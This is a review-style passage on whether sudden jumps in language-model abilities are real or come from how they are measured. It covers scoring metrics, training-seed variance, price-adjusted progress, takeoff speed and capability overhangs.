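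Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticise the smoother measures. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is 7,000 too low, so counting wrong digits may be a poor measure of arithmetic. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only if it scored above 100 on an index of how sudden the improvement was. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on that index, although most people would call the last step a jump.

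Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of three sizes through training and scored them on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance began to improve once the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain point. This was true for accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score.

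That result rules out all-or-nothing scoring as the only cause, but other parts of the protocol could still be responsible. The MMLU threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied also remained under the Brier score but faded without the lettered options, so a jump can persist when the scoring rule changes and still come from the answer format. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly recommends checking a claim of emergence against different prompts as well as different metrics.

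### Jumps that depend on luck in training

Scaling curves usually include one model of each size, and their shape may depend on which one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. On tasks such as adding longer numbers than those in the training data, models of the same size often fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size.

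Suppose that successful models score 90% and unsuccessful ones 10%, and that the chance of success is 30% at one size and 70% at the next. The average score rises from 34% to 66%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a jump from 10% to 90%, a 42% chance of no change and a 9% chance of a fall.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they could not handle the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. All the copies of a model three times as large scored at about the guessing level or better. The small models still formed two groups under a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule did not create the split.

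Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of the jumps inside Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated string of characters. The probability it assigned to the right character stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions, usually 1,000 training steps apart. The time of the jump varied between runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

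The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. When the researchers copied the patterns in 16 parts of the model from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version could do most of the task. The procedure probably did more than elicit an ability the earlier version already had, because the copied patterns came from a version that had learned the skill. The result is still strong evidence that something inside these small models changed quickly.

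Jumps may be rarer in large collections of models. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang examined two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. Scores on all twelve benchmarks changed gradually with size. But if different model families jump at different sizes, the average across families will still look gradual.

By late 2026 the usual position was that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches this conclusion. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) favors the metric explanation but proposes a test that could refute it for a given benchmark. Researchers would score models with both the usual rule and a continuous one, use the continuous scores of smaller models to predict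 where the usual score will jump, and check the prediction. A break in the continuous score would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

Schaeffer and colleagues changed only how they scored the models' outputs, so their work doesn't explain PaLM's gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The prompting changed the outputs themselves, under the same scoring rule.

### Progress that came with higher spending

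If part of a gain comes from running models at greater expense, it should shrink when researchers compare scores at the same price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried this with benchmark results and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted two formulas to scores on GPQA Diamond:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × time

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b′ × time + d × log(price of running the test).

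In the first formula, *b* is the ordinary rate of progress, and *b′* in the second is the rate at a constant price. The main sample contained only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly progress, *b* | At a constant price, *b′* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
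| AIME-style maths problems | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was therefore associated with higher spending. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the ordinary rate, and to 66% at the constant-price rate. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved models on maths and software without directly making them more expensive to run. The sample for SWE-bench Verified is too small to conclude much.

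The estimate for GPQA Diamond also depends on which models are included. For the seven models that had set a new record, the yearly rate was 1.00 both with and without the adjustment for price. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and price with confidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that "half" applies to the best models.

The price of a test depends on the model's size and the developer's profit margin as well as on how many tokens the model uses, and training a larger model is a change in the technology. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that half of the progress was an artefact of measurement. It is more useful as a correction for people with a fixed budget, because the models they could afford improved about half as fast on this test as the headline trend suggested. These people still benefited from falling prices, since the cost of reaching a given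 score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, even as the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

### Sudden or gradual progress

These disputes bear on whether AI will become dangerous or transformative suddenly or gradually. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer suggests that his team's result may put to rest the worry about large models with unpredictable abilities. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses the result and predicts that people will see any such danger "coming from far away".

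This is more than the evidence supports. A smooth measure gives a warning only if somebody has chosen it in advance, tracks it for the dangerous task and knows what value corresponds to success. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, agrees with the writer Gwern and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that smooth curves miss what matters. The comment points out that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with how well it predicted a standard collection of text. Wei also notes that emergence can include risks as well as abilities. Judging whether a cyberattack works is more like checking for an exact match than counting wrong digits.

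Gradual progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than its neighbours. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI progresses without a sudden break but takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

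If the jumps come from the measurement, the underlying ability grows fairly steadily but standard tests can lag far behind it. A regulator who relies on a fixed protocol could learn that a model has crossed a danger threshold long after it happened. If the jumps come from the technology, the timing of progress depends on inventions, which are much harder to extrapolate than compute. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) develops this idea by treating progress as the product of two components, the base model and reasoning. In its account, growth can look steady for years because a new breakthrough arrives as an older one slows down, but growth ends if the breakthroughs stop.

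*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, offers some evidence on how abrupt the arrival of reasoning models was. A forecaster who extended the scale's trend in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated later progress. Every model that set a new high on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the new technique clearly mattered, but across many benchmarks it looks like a modest acceleration rather than a leap.

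### Unused ability

One argument for sudden progress is that unused ability, called an overhang, builds up in models and that a new method can release it all at once. In the invented family of models, the jump is larger the longer people overlook the new prompt. The prompt would have added 10 points to model A's score, 18 to B's, 26 to C's, 34 to D's and 42 to E's. If somebody had discovered the prompt in year 2, the best-known score would have risen by 22 points that year, from 10% to 32%. A discovery in year 5 would have raised it by 46 points, from 22% to 68%.

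Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forecast of this kind in June 2024. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that he expected training compute and better algorithms each to add half an order of magnitude of progress a year, plus separate "unhobbling" gains from methods such as chains of thought and scaffolds. He also pointed to an overhang in inference compute and asked what models might do if they could use millions of tokens. AISI's later tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens support him for some kinds of task, including hacking challenges.

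A large, sudden release of capability would happen only if the gap between what models can do and what people get out of them grew, and a single method then closed much of it.

The evidence on whether the gap grows is mixed. In 2022, a chain of thought helped larger models most, as in the invented family, but in the newer comparison by Aali and colleagues, the smallest model gained the most. Developers also train successful techniques into their models, which leaves less unused ability to discover. Such training works best for tasks with answers that a program can check, so more unused ability may remain in work that is hard to grade.

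New methods also usually follow weaker versions. Researchers fine-tuned models to write intermediate steps in 2021, got the same behaviour with prompts in 2022, and then combined it with majority voting. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had explicitly trained to reason. Each step produced some of the gain, which fits the modest acceleration on the combined scale. Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more suddenly, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 when its scaffold changed.

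Once released, a prompt or scaffold can spread faster than a new model, because it is very easy to copy and works on models that people already have, including downloaded ones that no developer can withdraw. An assessment that a model is safe can therefore become outdated without any change to the model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that evaluators who find an inability repeat the test on each new model. This is too narrow, because they should also repeat it on old models when a new method appears.

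"Overhang" can also refer to a compute overhang, which is hardware that developers could use for much larger training runs but haven't yet. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a small compute overhang makes gradual progress more likely, and that a moratorium on large training runs would increase it. But a moratorium could reduce unused ability, the gap between the best-known score and what existing models could do, because models would stop improving while people kept finding better ways to use them.
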